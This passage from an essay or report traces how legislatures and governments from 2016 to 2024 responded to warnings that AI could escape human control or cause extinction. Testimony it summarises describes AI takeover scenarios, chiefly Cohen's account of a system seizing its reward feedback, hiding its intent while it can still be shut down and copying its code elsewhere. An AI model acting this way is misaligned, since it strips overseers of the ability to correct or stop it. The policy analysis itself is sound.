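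He did raise the other danger. Route Fifty (2016) quotes him asking the witnesses, "in a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports that he also asked whether Musk was right to worry about "summoning the demon". The witnesses saw no imminent threat. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, compared current systems to "idiot savants". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said Skynet's abilities were nowhere near possible, but he thought it was already worth asking how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

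Greg Brockman testified as a co-founder of OpenAI, which Musk had helped to start the year before. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reports that he put general AI "ten to a hundred years away" and thought it more important to work on questions that people could already answer. The low end of that range was November 2026, but the accounts of the hearing do not record any senator asking what the government should do if it proved right.

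As in the Commons, a politician asked about the Terminator and scientists reassured him. CRA noted that the panel's main and most frequent recommendation was federal investment in basic research, some of which would go to CRA's members. Moore said the shortage of trained people kept him awake at night. The witnesses all agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers, and Brockman wanted the government to help coordinate work on safety. But a senator worried about China would have concluded mainly that the country needed to develop AI faster.

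### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk made his case to politicians in person, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Nevada's Republican governor, Brian Sandoval, who had invited him, asked with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. According to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), Musk agreed that robots would "do everything better than us", but said he worried about more than jobs. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and said that by the time governments reacted it would be too late.

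In 2014 Musk was only starting to favour "some regulatory oversight". At the governors' conference, he offered the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety, as a model. Rindels, in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*, quotes him saying that competition pushed companies to keep up with one another, and that regulators should tell all of them, "let's pause and make sure this is safe". He doubted that companies would leave the country over reasonable rules, since Boeing had not.

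Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he still did not understand what regulations Musk wanted "beyond slow down". Musk replied that the government should set up an agency to gain "insight" into the technology, and then make rules to protect the public, but he did not say what the rules should require. Governors were also the wrong people to ask, because an aviation-style regulator for AI would have to be federal.

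John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was more receptive. He told KPBS (2017) that he had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else he heard that weekend, and he began to look into what states could do.

The Associated Press reported that Musk also used the conference to lobby governors privately about state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. This did not help his case on AI, though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A governor could understandably have found it odd to hear both requests from him in the same weekend.

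Hagemann (2017), of the Washington think tank the Niskanen Center, argued against Musk a few days later in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*. He wrote that alarm about new technologies usually peaks and then fades, as it did with cars and the internet. He also thought strict rules would drive research abroad, since software and capital cross borders easily. The second objection is serious, and explains why many later proposals would require a treaty. The historical comparison is weaker, because nobody had a similar argument that the car might end civilisation.

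Hagemann also quoted, as a reason to relax, the White House's view from nine months earlier that machines were very unlikely to match human intelligence within 20 years. The officials had used that estimate to explain why long-term concerns should not drive policy, but they had still recommended research on them.

### The European Parliament

The starkest wording of the period was in a draft report on civil law rules for robotics, which Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, prepared for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in May 2016. It appeared in a recital, a clause that gives reasons for a text, about machines more intelligent than people. The recital had changed by the time the full Parliament adopted a resolution based on the report on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions.

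| | Draft of May 2016 | Resolution of February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI surpass human intellectual capacity? | Possibly | Possibly |
| When? | Within a few decades | In the long term |
| What might follow, if people do not prepare? | A challenge to humanity's control of its creation, and perhaps to its control of its own destiny and its survival | Nothing stated |

The members therefore kept the premise but moved it further into the future, and they deleted the conclusion. Elsewhere in the resolution they declared that humans must have control over intelligent machines at all times, but they did not explain in the final text why anyone doubted that humans would.

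In Washington and the Commons, the usual response to warnings of extinction had been to discuss jobs instead. The European Parliament, by contrast, weakened the part of the draft about jobs as well. Delvaux had wanted governments to consider a basic income in case robots took much of the work, but the majority removed this proposal, to her annoyance.

The remaining text dealt mostly with liability, including who pays when a robot causes damage, whether owners or makers should carry compulsory insurance, and whether the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". The members also asked for a European agency for robotics and AI. A legal affairs committee writing about civil law was likely to focus on liability. Liability law deters people from causing harm by making them pay for it afterwards, so it is of limited use against the risk of extinction.

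The resolution could not bind anyone. In it, the Parliament asked the European Commission to propose EU legislation, which normally only the Commission can do.

### The Lords committee on AI

A House of Lords select committee chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The peers discussed superintelligence but judged that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

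The House of Lords (2018) debated the report on 19 November. Clement-Jones said the committee had spent nine months on the inquiry, read some 225 written submissions and held 22 sessions of oral evidence. Members had also visited DeepMind and taken a training session on neural networks. He described a background of "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" on one side and blind optimism on the other. The committee, he said, was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", and the evidence had persuaded members that the risks of widespread AI could be avoided or their impact reduced.

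The committee's remit was the "economic, ethical and social implications" of AI, and its 74 recommendations followed it closely. They included:

- a growth fund for small companies, and better access to data for them;
- audits of the datasets used to train AI, so that old prejudices did not pass into new systems;
- retraining throughout working life, and the ethics of technology in the school curriculum;
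- a review of whether large technology companies were monopolising data;
- a voluntary scheme to tell consumers when AI was making significant decisions about them.

The peers wanted existing regulators to oversee AI rather than a new one, and proposed five ethical principles as the basis of a code for every sector. The last principle, that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings, came closest to addressing the fear of losing control. But it covers only power that people choose to give AI, whereas Hawking and Russell were worried about a system that acquires such power without anyone deciding to grant it.

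The committee could be criticised for missing the largest risk. "Mundane" and "pressing" describe how familiar a risk is and how soon it will arrive, not how bad it would be. Owen Cotton-Barratt had told the MPs two years earlier that severity mattered too. A peer could accept that biased datasets were more urgent and still want someone to work on existential risk.

In the committee's defence, AI in 2018 was narrow, and a committee advising ministers will naturally prefer problems they can already see. But it did not apply that standard to every subject. In the November debate Lord Hollick, a Labour member of the committee, admitted that there was "as yet no substantive body of evidence" on what AI would do to productivity, work and incomes. Predictions of job losses ranged from 10 per cent of the workforce to nearly 40. The committee had still called for large public investment in skills,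 sensibly reasoning that people would need it whatever the scale of the disruption. Nobody seems to have applied the same reasoning to the risk of losing control of AI.

Clement-Jones gave the government's response a "mixed scorecard". Ministers had accepted the need for public trust and a national retraining scheme, but the education department was defensive about skills shortages. The Ministry of Defence kept a definition of autonomous weapons that no other country shared. Clement-Jones found this "deeply worrying", especially as Britain appeared to be developing autonomous drones. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member, was more concerned that the public might reject AI, as it had genetically modified food, if people felt left out. He cited Mary Warnock's work on reproductive technology as the way to avoid this. The MPs' witnesses had used the same two examples in 2016.

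### The Lords committee on risk planning

In 2020 the Lords set up a committee to examine how the government assesses and plans for extreme risks. It was more likely than any other committee to take up existential risk from AI. One member, the astronomer Lord Rees, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and another, Lord Browne of Ladyton, was a visiting researcher there. On 13 January 2021 the committee questioned Simon Beard from the same centre; Stephen Cave, director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; John Thornhill, innovation editor of the Financial Times; and a manager from Rolls-Royce.

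Existential risk from AI came up directly once in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), when Thornhill mentioned that Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks held opposite views on it. Nobody followed this up, and most of the transcript is about other subjects. Beard warned that he would "sound a bit like a doom-monger" and then talked about food supply, electricity and climate change. Rees asked whether AI would make cyberattacks worse. Cave regretted that newspapers illustrated AI with pictures of the Terminator, when the real thing was closer to "big data".

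The witnesses explained why the government's system would struggle to notice such a risk. Every few years officials compile a classified national security risk assessment and publish a shorter register based on it. Beard said the assessment covered only the immediate future and treated risks as events that strike from outside, such as attacks and accidents, with little attention to dangers that build up inside a system. A technology that might become uncontrollable in 20 years is neither imminent nor an outside event, so the assessment would probably miss it, however bad the outcome would be.

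Cave argued that the register mixed up causes, such as cyberattacks, with outcomes, such as civil unrest, and that AI could contribute to nearly all of them. A committee considering the risks of steam engines 200 years ago, he suggested, might have written rules about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of war. He wanted officials to start from the outcomes they most wished to avoid and work backwards to the technologies that made them more likely. This method could have covered loss of control over AI, but his examples were the collapse of infrastructure, unrest and the failure of democracy.

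Beard gave a recent example of planning for the wrong disease. A national biosecurity strategy had recommended general defences against any disease, including stocks of protective equipment. Policymakers instead followed the risk assessment, which had singled out influenza, but the disease that arrived was caused by a coronavirus.

The pandemic shaped the committee's conclusions too. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021, the peers found that the government's centralised and opaque risk assessment had left the country vulnerable. They recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, and much more openness. These general remedies for bad planning would help with an AI catastrophe that gave some warning and left a society able to recover, but they would not prevent one.

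### What the responses had in common

All these bodies heard, mostly from people who worked on AI, that general AI was far off or deeply uncertain. It was reasonable to listen to the experts of the day, but the bodies deserve a little blame for treating "decades away" as a reason to stop discussing the risk, since governments routinely plan decades ahead for pensions and nuclear waste.

The senators turned from the warnings to competition with China, the European Parliament to liability, and the Lords to ethics and skills and later to resilience. Each body was already responsible for the subject it turned to. The White House was the most candid, because it stated the fear in full and gave an argument for setting it aside that others could check. Ducey asked the most useful question, which was what a politician who believed Musk ought to do.

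The Americans had also gone furthest in asking how anyone would know that general AI was getting closer. By the time of the Lords hearing in January 2021, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write articles after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each task. These abilities look much like the second and third signs on the White House's list. Thornhill told the peers that he had enjoyed playing with GPT-3 and found it "quite phenomenal", but his worry was disinformation.

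## 2023: warnings of extinction reach heads of government

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. When politicians asked researchers about losing control of AI in 2016, most told them not to worry, but in the spring of 2023 some of the most eminent people in the field began to express worry publicly. By early November, the President of the European Commission and the British Prime Minister had both quoted a warning of extinction in major speeches, and the Prime Minister had held an international summit.

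### Three warnings

The first of these warnings, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), became public on 29 March. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause that others could verify. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that AI research in general could continue, and so could the use of products already on the market.

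The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Governor Ducey had asked Musk in 2017 what to do "beyond slow down", and these proposals gave politicians specific options.

The letter raised four questions: whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. It did not mention extinction. The first two questions were familiar political subjects, and a government could respond to them without addressing the other two.

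Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, signed the letter. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the first day. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also lists Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the American politician Andrew Yang. Mila (2023) announced that Yoshua Bengio, who is a pioneer of deep learning and works at the institute, had signed. The number of signatures later passed 31,000, but no leading laboratory paused.

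On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, had left Google. Swoboda and colleagues write that he left mainly to be free to criticise the company. Hinton denied this at the time. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He had once believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He had not signed the letter, however, and he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". He wanted far more work on how to control such machines.

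The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, avoided this disagreement by asking for less. On 30 May it published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly endorsed a warning about their own product.

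The sentence did not mention a pause, a regulator or a treaty, which is surely why people who disagreed about all three could sign it, and why a politician could quote it without promising anything.

### Laughter at the White House

The American government was first asked about the pause letter the day after it appeared, at a White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Peter Doocy of Fox News said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on safety and civil rights published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" that was under way.

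Doocy then turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who thought the letter far too mild. He quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who complimented him on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She mentioned the comprehensive process for the third of five times and eventually thanked him for the drama. The next reporter, who wanted to ask about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

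Doocy was playing for laughs himself, so the laughter shows little about what officials privately believed, but it does show how easily Jean-Pierre, as press secretary, could avoid saying whether she thought Yudkowsky's claim was false, or why. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes more fully his specific claim that death was the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances".

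The administration became more serious within weeks. In early May Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and President Biden stopped by. According to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*, Harris told them that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. This was still about product safety, though, and a company with an excellent record on product safety can go on to build something that nobody can control.

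### Altman's worst fear

On 16 May Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then listed his concerns, including disinformation, fraud and housing discrimination, and said that perhaps the biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

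*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Blumenthal began the questioning by reading Altman his own statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He immediately added, "You may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs", and asked Altman whether he shared that concern and what his own biggest nightmare was.

The forum post *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* noted at the time that Altman did not correct him. Altman replied that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He said it would eliminate some jobs entirely, but he expected much better ones to replace them. Within about a minute, the discussion had moved from the threat to humanity's existence to skills, with Christina Montgomery of IBM citing her company's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030.

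Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, said that artificial general intelligence would replace a large fraction of jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and Marcus did not think it was employment. Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. He did not mention extinction, and Blumenthal did not ask what "quite wrong" meant. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, then asked about elections. Hawley's own list of dangers, as reported in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023), starts with lost jobs and lost privacy and moves on to manipulation.

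It is hard to tell whether Altman was being tactful or evasive. In his opening statement he had asked the government to consider licensing and testing models above a certain level of capability, a policy that makes most sense if the danger is severe. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. But senators who had only his testimony could reasonably have concluded that he was worried about much the same things as they were.

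### The July hearing

The same subcommittee heard from Bengio, Russell and Amodei on 25 July. Blumenthal no longer misread the warning. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he says he kept hearing the word "scary" at home in Connecticut. He told people about cures for diseases, but the picture of a machine out of control held their attention. He said the witnesses' written testimony, which mentioned "potentially even human extinction", reinforced the nightmare. A few minutes later he said that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

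Bengio said that he and many colleagues had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He asked for licences for developers, much more research on safety, and, since no regulation would work perfectly, separate research on how to defend against an AI that had escaped control. He roughly estimated that good regulation might make such a "rogue AI" a hundred times less likely.

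Russell recalled that Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival. He proposed a kill switch that would be triggered if a system broke into other computers or copied itself, and said the government should force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules. If a company had to prove that its product would never break the rules again before it could resume sales, he argued, it would have a strong incentive to find out how the product worked. Russell preferred this to relying on public research because, by his estimate, private investors were putting some $10 billion a month into general AI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation.

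Amodei divided the risks into short, medium and long term, and talked mainly about the medium term. The short-term risks included bias and misinformation, and the long-term ones included threats to humanity from truly autonomous systems. For the medium term, he described six months of work by Anthropic and biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people make biological weapons. They found that current models could supply some of the steps that are not in textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating the trend, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them in two to three years. Focusing on bioweapons was shrewd, because senators already had agencies, experts and a vocabulary for dealing with them.

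Blumenthal first asked this panel about the 2024 election, saying that nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked about faked campaign videos and phone scams. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, described a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan, and Kenyan contractors who earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. These were good questions, and several exposed real abuses, but they kept three of the people best qualified to discuss losing control of AI on other subjects for much of the afternoon.

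Blumenthal returned to "superhuman AI" in his second round of questions. He imagined a system that decided on its own to poison Washington's water supply, and asked whether humans could develop countermeasures. Amodei thought such autonomous systems might not come much later than the biological risks, and he worried about developing countermeasures in time. Blumenthal called for a new agency that would conduct research as well as write rules. He said of the pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

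Blumenthal took the risk much more seriously than Cruz had in 2016. He also noticed the weakness in the administration's main achievement of that summer, a set of safety commitments from seven large AI companies, which he called "unspecific and unenforceable". But the bill he and Hawley had so far introduced would let people sue AI companies, which is a sensible protection against harms such as defamation by a chatbot but does not address extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

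### Von der Leyen and Sunak

On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. Few politicians had gone so far in such a formal setting. She used the quotation to introduce a programme of guardrails, common governance and help for innovators, most of which was already in place. The guardrails were the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had first drafted in 2021. The main new idea was an international panel of scientists, modelled on the one for climate change, to advise governments on AI's risks and benefits. She also offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers.

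Rishi Sunak's government was initially less focused on extinction risk. In March it published a policy white paper that left AI to existing regulators and promised to encourage innovation. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, mainly so that Britain could build and use them safely and compete with other countries.

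On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The official account lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed, after disinformation and national security. When the statement on extinction appeared six days later, Sunak said the government was looking at it very carefully. In June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He also appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had recently written an article against the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce's main job became testing the most advanced models for danger.

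Sunak set out his reasoning at the Royal Society on 26 October. He first warned that terrorists and criminals might use AI to make weapons or commit fraud. In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, humanity could "lose control of AI completely", and he read out the statement on extinction. He then said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, but argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act.

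These two messages are consistent, because a government can work on a danger that is unlikely this year without expecting its citizens to lose sleep over it. Officials similarly concluded in a paper published that week that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. Sunak's proposals were modest compared with the danger he had described. He would not "rush to regulate", because he did not think the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. Instead, he would turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, so that companies were no longer "marking their own homework".

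### Bletchley

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing had broken codes during the war. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise it as the Prime Minister's representative, explained its purpose to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee a week later. (The committee had by then added "Innovation" to its name, and was finishing an inquiry of its own into AI.)

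GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024. He argued that more money reliably produced more capable systems, but that even their makers could not predict what those systems would be able to do, and that anyone would be able to use them once they were released. He called this period the calm before the storm, though he assured the MPs that it was "not a doom and gloom story".

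He used "safety" to mean two things. The first was knowing what powerful systems could do and limiting who could use them for what. The second was whether a system's actions matched its user's intentions, which is close to the problem that worried Hinton and Russell. But the government's security testing concentrated on the first, especially on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Clifford said that in the summer he would have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. He reported four results beyond that.

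| Result | Who agreed | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| The Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Nothing binding |
| A "State of the Science" report, with Bengio as chair | The same countries | Nominating experts |
| Government testing of new models before release | Nine companies, the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea | Access to models, by voluntary agreement |
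| Two more summits | South Korea and France as hosts | Meeting in about six months and a year |

The governments recognised in the declaration a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and mentioned problems of control. They did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Getting the United States and China to sign any common text on the subject was an achievement, and it probably required some vague wording.

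Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the declaration was binding, and Clifford said it was a communiqué and created no formal obligations. The companies could also "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The institute was not asking for full access to the models' inner workings, because Clifford thought it was enough to test each model in the form the public would use.

Aaron Bell, a Conservative, asked why China had not joined the agreement on testing. Clifford said there had been no quarrel, but Chinese and Western companies did not serve customers in each other's markets, and the two sides did not cooperate on security. That is a good reason if the danger is a customer who wants to build a weapon, but a poor one if it is a system that escapes human control, because such a system would be unlikely to stay within its maker's market.

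At the end of the session, Stephen Metcalfe, who had taken part in the 2016 inquiry, asked whether AI might become sentient. Clifford thought this extremely unlikely and also irrelevant, since someone killed by a killer robot would not care whether it was sentient. He added that very intelligent people in the field considered human-level AI "totally possible" within the decade, and that the summit was "a small step" towards preparing for it.

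Sunak had ended the summit by interviewing Musk on stage in London. Many of the next day's headlines were about Musk's prediction that there would come a point where "no job is needed".

### The charge of distraction

Critics had objected to the new alarm from the start. The first work the pause letter cited in its footnotes was a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days of the letter's release, all four replied that the harms that mattered were already happening and that people and companies, not imaginary digital minds, were responsible for them. In June an editorial in Nature called for an end to talk of doomsday. Gebru questioned the motives of people who invested heavily in AI companies and then warned about AI, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention to go to known problems. On the eve of the summit,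 more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak that the summit neglected the workers and communities AI affected most.

Harris made the point most effectively, in a speech in London on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" That is not what philosophers mean by the word, but it was clever politics, because she applied the most frightening word in the debate to harms that governments already knew how to regulate.

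Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the charge as a causal claim. One of the steps they list in it is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They also point out that even if such talk did bring in investment, some of the money could pay for work on present problems.

The claim that talk of extinction suits AI companies also has exceptions. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, was sceptical of the more futuristic predictions and wanted attention on current problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the summit's focus on doomsday. Companies that hoped to release powerful models with few restrictions had good reason to play down the risk of extinction, while those that favoured licensing may have had good reason to play it up, since a licence can keep out competitors. These motives are weak evidence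 about whether the risk is real.

Others replied that the two sets of concerns do not compete. In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, called for three American policies to address both present and future harms. Clifford told the MPs that he rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, and Emran Mian, the senior official beside him, said the press had "massively oversold" it. One of the summit's sessions had dealt with bias, and researchers showed there that a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

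The committee's chair, the Conservative Greg Clark, was not satisfied. He read out a long list of AI uses, from screening tenants to predicting reoffending, for which the White House was drafting detailed requirements for federal agencies. He then asked Mian whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes at the coming general election, and Mian did not know. The government had just announced its last legislative programme before that election, which did not include an AI bill. Mian explained that ministers had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked powers, but Clark thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if none of them needed more.

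Sunak's government had chosen to rely on existing regulators in March, before he showed any public interest in extinction, and it did so to encourage business. This is evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction distracted it from regulating. The critics have a stronger case about time. Mian said that both the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State had dedicated a "massive amount of time" to the summit, and they could not spend those hours on tenants or deepfakes. In the Senate, by contrast, questions about elections, music and wages left less time for loss of control.

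Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They published the results in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then measured how much participants worried about different risks. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

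Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation, contrary to the charge that such warnings distract from those harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about the existential ones, so their concern about immediate harms had plenty of room to fall.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about anything else. They are much weaker evidence about politicians, because a participant can be very worried about two things at once, but a minister has limited time to work on both. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than months of lobbying, briefings and summits. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, while critics of Bletchley mostly objected to how Sunak used his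 time.

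## 2023 and 2024: two Westminster inquiries weigh existential risk

Two parliamentary committees studied AI in the months around the Bletchley summit, and both heard witnesses explain how people might permanently lose control of it. The Commons committee, chaired by Greg Clark, put existential risk last on a list of twelve challenges. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee decided before its first hearing to look three years ahead, and concluded that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated.

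### "It could kill everyone"

The Commons inquiry into the governance of AI held its first hearing on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared and two months before the pause letter. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that Clark began the session by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had suggested, at his request, for such an inquiry. They concerned ethics and transparency, the effect on jobs, and the balance between innovation and protecting the public, but not the loss of control of AI. Clark thought them uncannily like the committee's own.

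The first two witnesses were Michael Osborne, who in 2016 had told MPs that general-purpose machines were a very distant prospect, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked Cohen what risks AI systems posed to their users and to people who encountered them in everyday life. He replied that superhuman AI, meaning AI that could do almost any task better than people, posed a different class of risk and that "it could kill everyone".

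Cohen compared training AI to training animals with treats. A dog learns to do whatever earns it treats, but if it finds the treat cupboard it no longer needs to obey. A bear in the woods would probably just take the bag of treats. Developers train AI over the long term in a broadly similar way, he said, using feedback instead of treats. A weak system can get good feedback only by doing what people want, but a system capable of gaining power in the world could take over the feedback itself, and its algorithm would direct it to do so. Cohen said it would then put as much energy as it could into keeping control, leaving none for humans.

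Cohen thought the danger came from agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, not from systems that only make predictions, including those that imitate people. He argued that governments could ban those agent designs and still leave an enormous range of valuable AI on the market. The rules would apply to the algorithm that produced a model, so inspectors would not need to understand the finished model's inner workings. His distinction is harder to apply now that companies use rewards to train language models, which began as predictors, to carry out long tasks.

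Stephen Metcalfe asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen agreed that people could do so today, but said that a system much smarter than humans would avoid raising suspicion while people could still shut it down, and might first copy its code to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this an unrealistic scenario, declined to go down "that rabbit hole", and asked whether developers could at least check that a system behaved predictably. Cohen said that running many tests would not help much if the worry was something truly catastrophic.

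Aaron Bell wondered whether the fear of AI resembled the earlier fear that CERN's particle accelerator might accidentally end the universe. Cohen said the two looked similar at first, but that when academics looked closer, they stopped worrying about CERN and still found AI concerning. Bell also doubted that global regulation would hold, since nobody would have to follow the rules. Cohen asked him to imagine countries racing to reach a button on Mars that was labelled "geopolitical dominance" but would actually kill everyone. No country that understood the button would join the race. This argument depends on countries agreeing about what the button does, but they do not agree, and a government that believes the label has a strong reason to race.

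Osborne agreed with Cohen and called the bleak scenario realistic, because a technology that captured human intelligence could threaten us as we had threatened the dodo. He did not think it was imminent. His more pressing concern was a "massive AI arms race" between the United States and China and among technology companies. He said Google had announced that, because of competition from OpenAI, it would reconsider how much risk to accept in releasing AI. Clark asked whether "arms race" was a metaphor. Osborne said it was literal, since AI could control drones and interpret satellite images. He took some hope from the record on nuclear weapons, which governments had regulated fairly well for decades.

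Cohen saw a small chance that superhuman AI would arrive within five years and some chance that it would not arrive for another 60. He warned that the world might still look much the same only months before it arrived.

The next panel was about business. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative, said that Britain had to embrace the opportunity "despite some of the apocalyptic things that we need to regulate properly", and asked the representative of techUK, a trade association, what excited them. The representative said that during the pandemic the online grocer Ocado had used an algorithm to work out that it should stop selling bottled water for a while, which freed enough space in its vans to serve 6,000 more customers a week.

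### Twelfth of twelve

The committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023. The statement on extinction had appeared three months earlier, and Cohen's view no longer looked eccentric. The MPs set out twelve challenges for policymakers: bias, privacy, misrepresentation, access to data, access to computing power, the "black box" problem of systems that nobody can explain, open-source models, copyright, liability, employment, international coordination and, finally, the "existential challenge".

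Under that last heading they wrote that "some people think that AI is a major threat to human life", and that if this was possible, governance needed to protect national security. The committee had gone further than in 2016, when it quoted Hawking and his colleagues without saying what they feared. But the remedy does not match the danger Cohen had described. Security agencies mostly guard against hostile states, criminals and terrorists, whereas Cohen wanted rules against certain designs even when a well-meaning British company was using them.

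The MPs asked for a tightly focused AI bill in the next legislative programme, but ministers left it out that November. In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its white paper, the government kept its policy of relying on existing regulators, but accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate once the risks were better understood.

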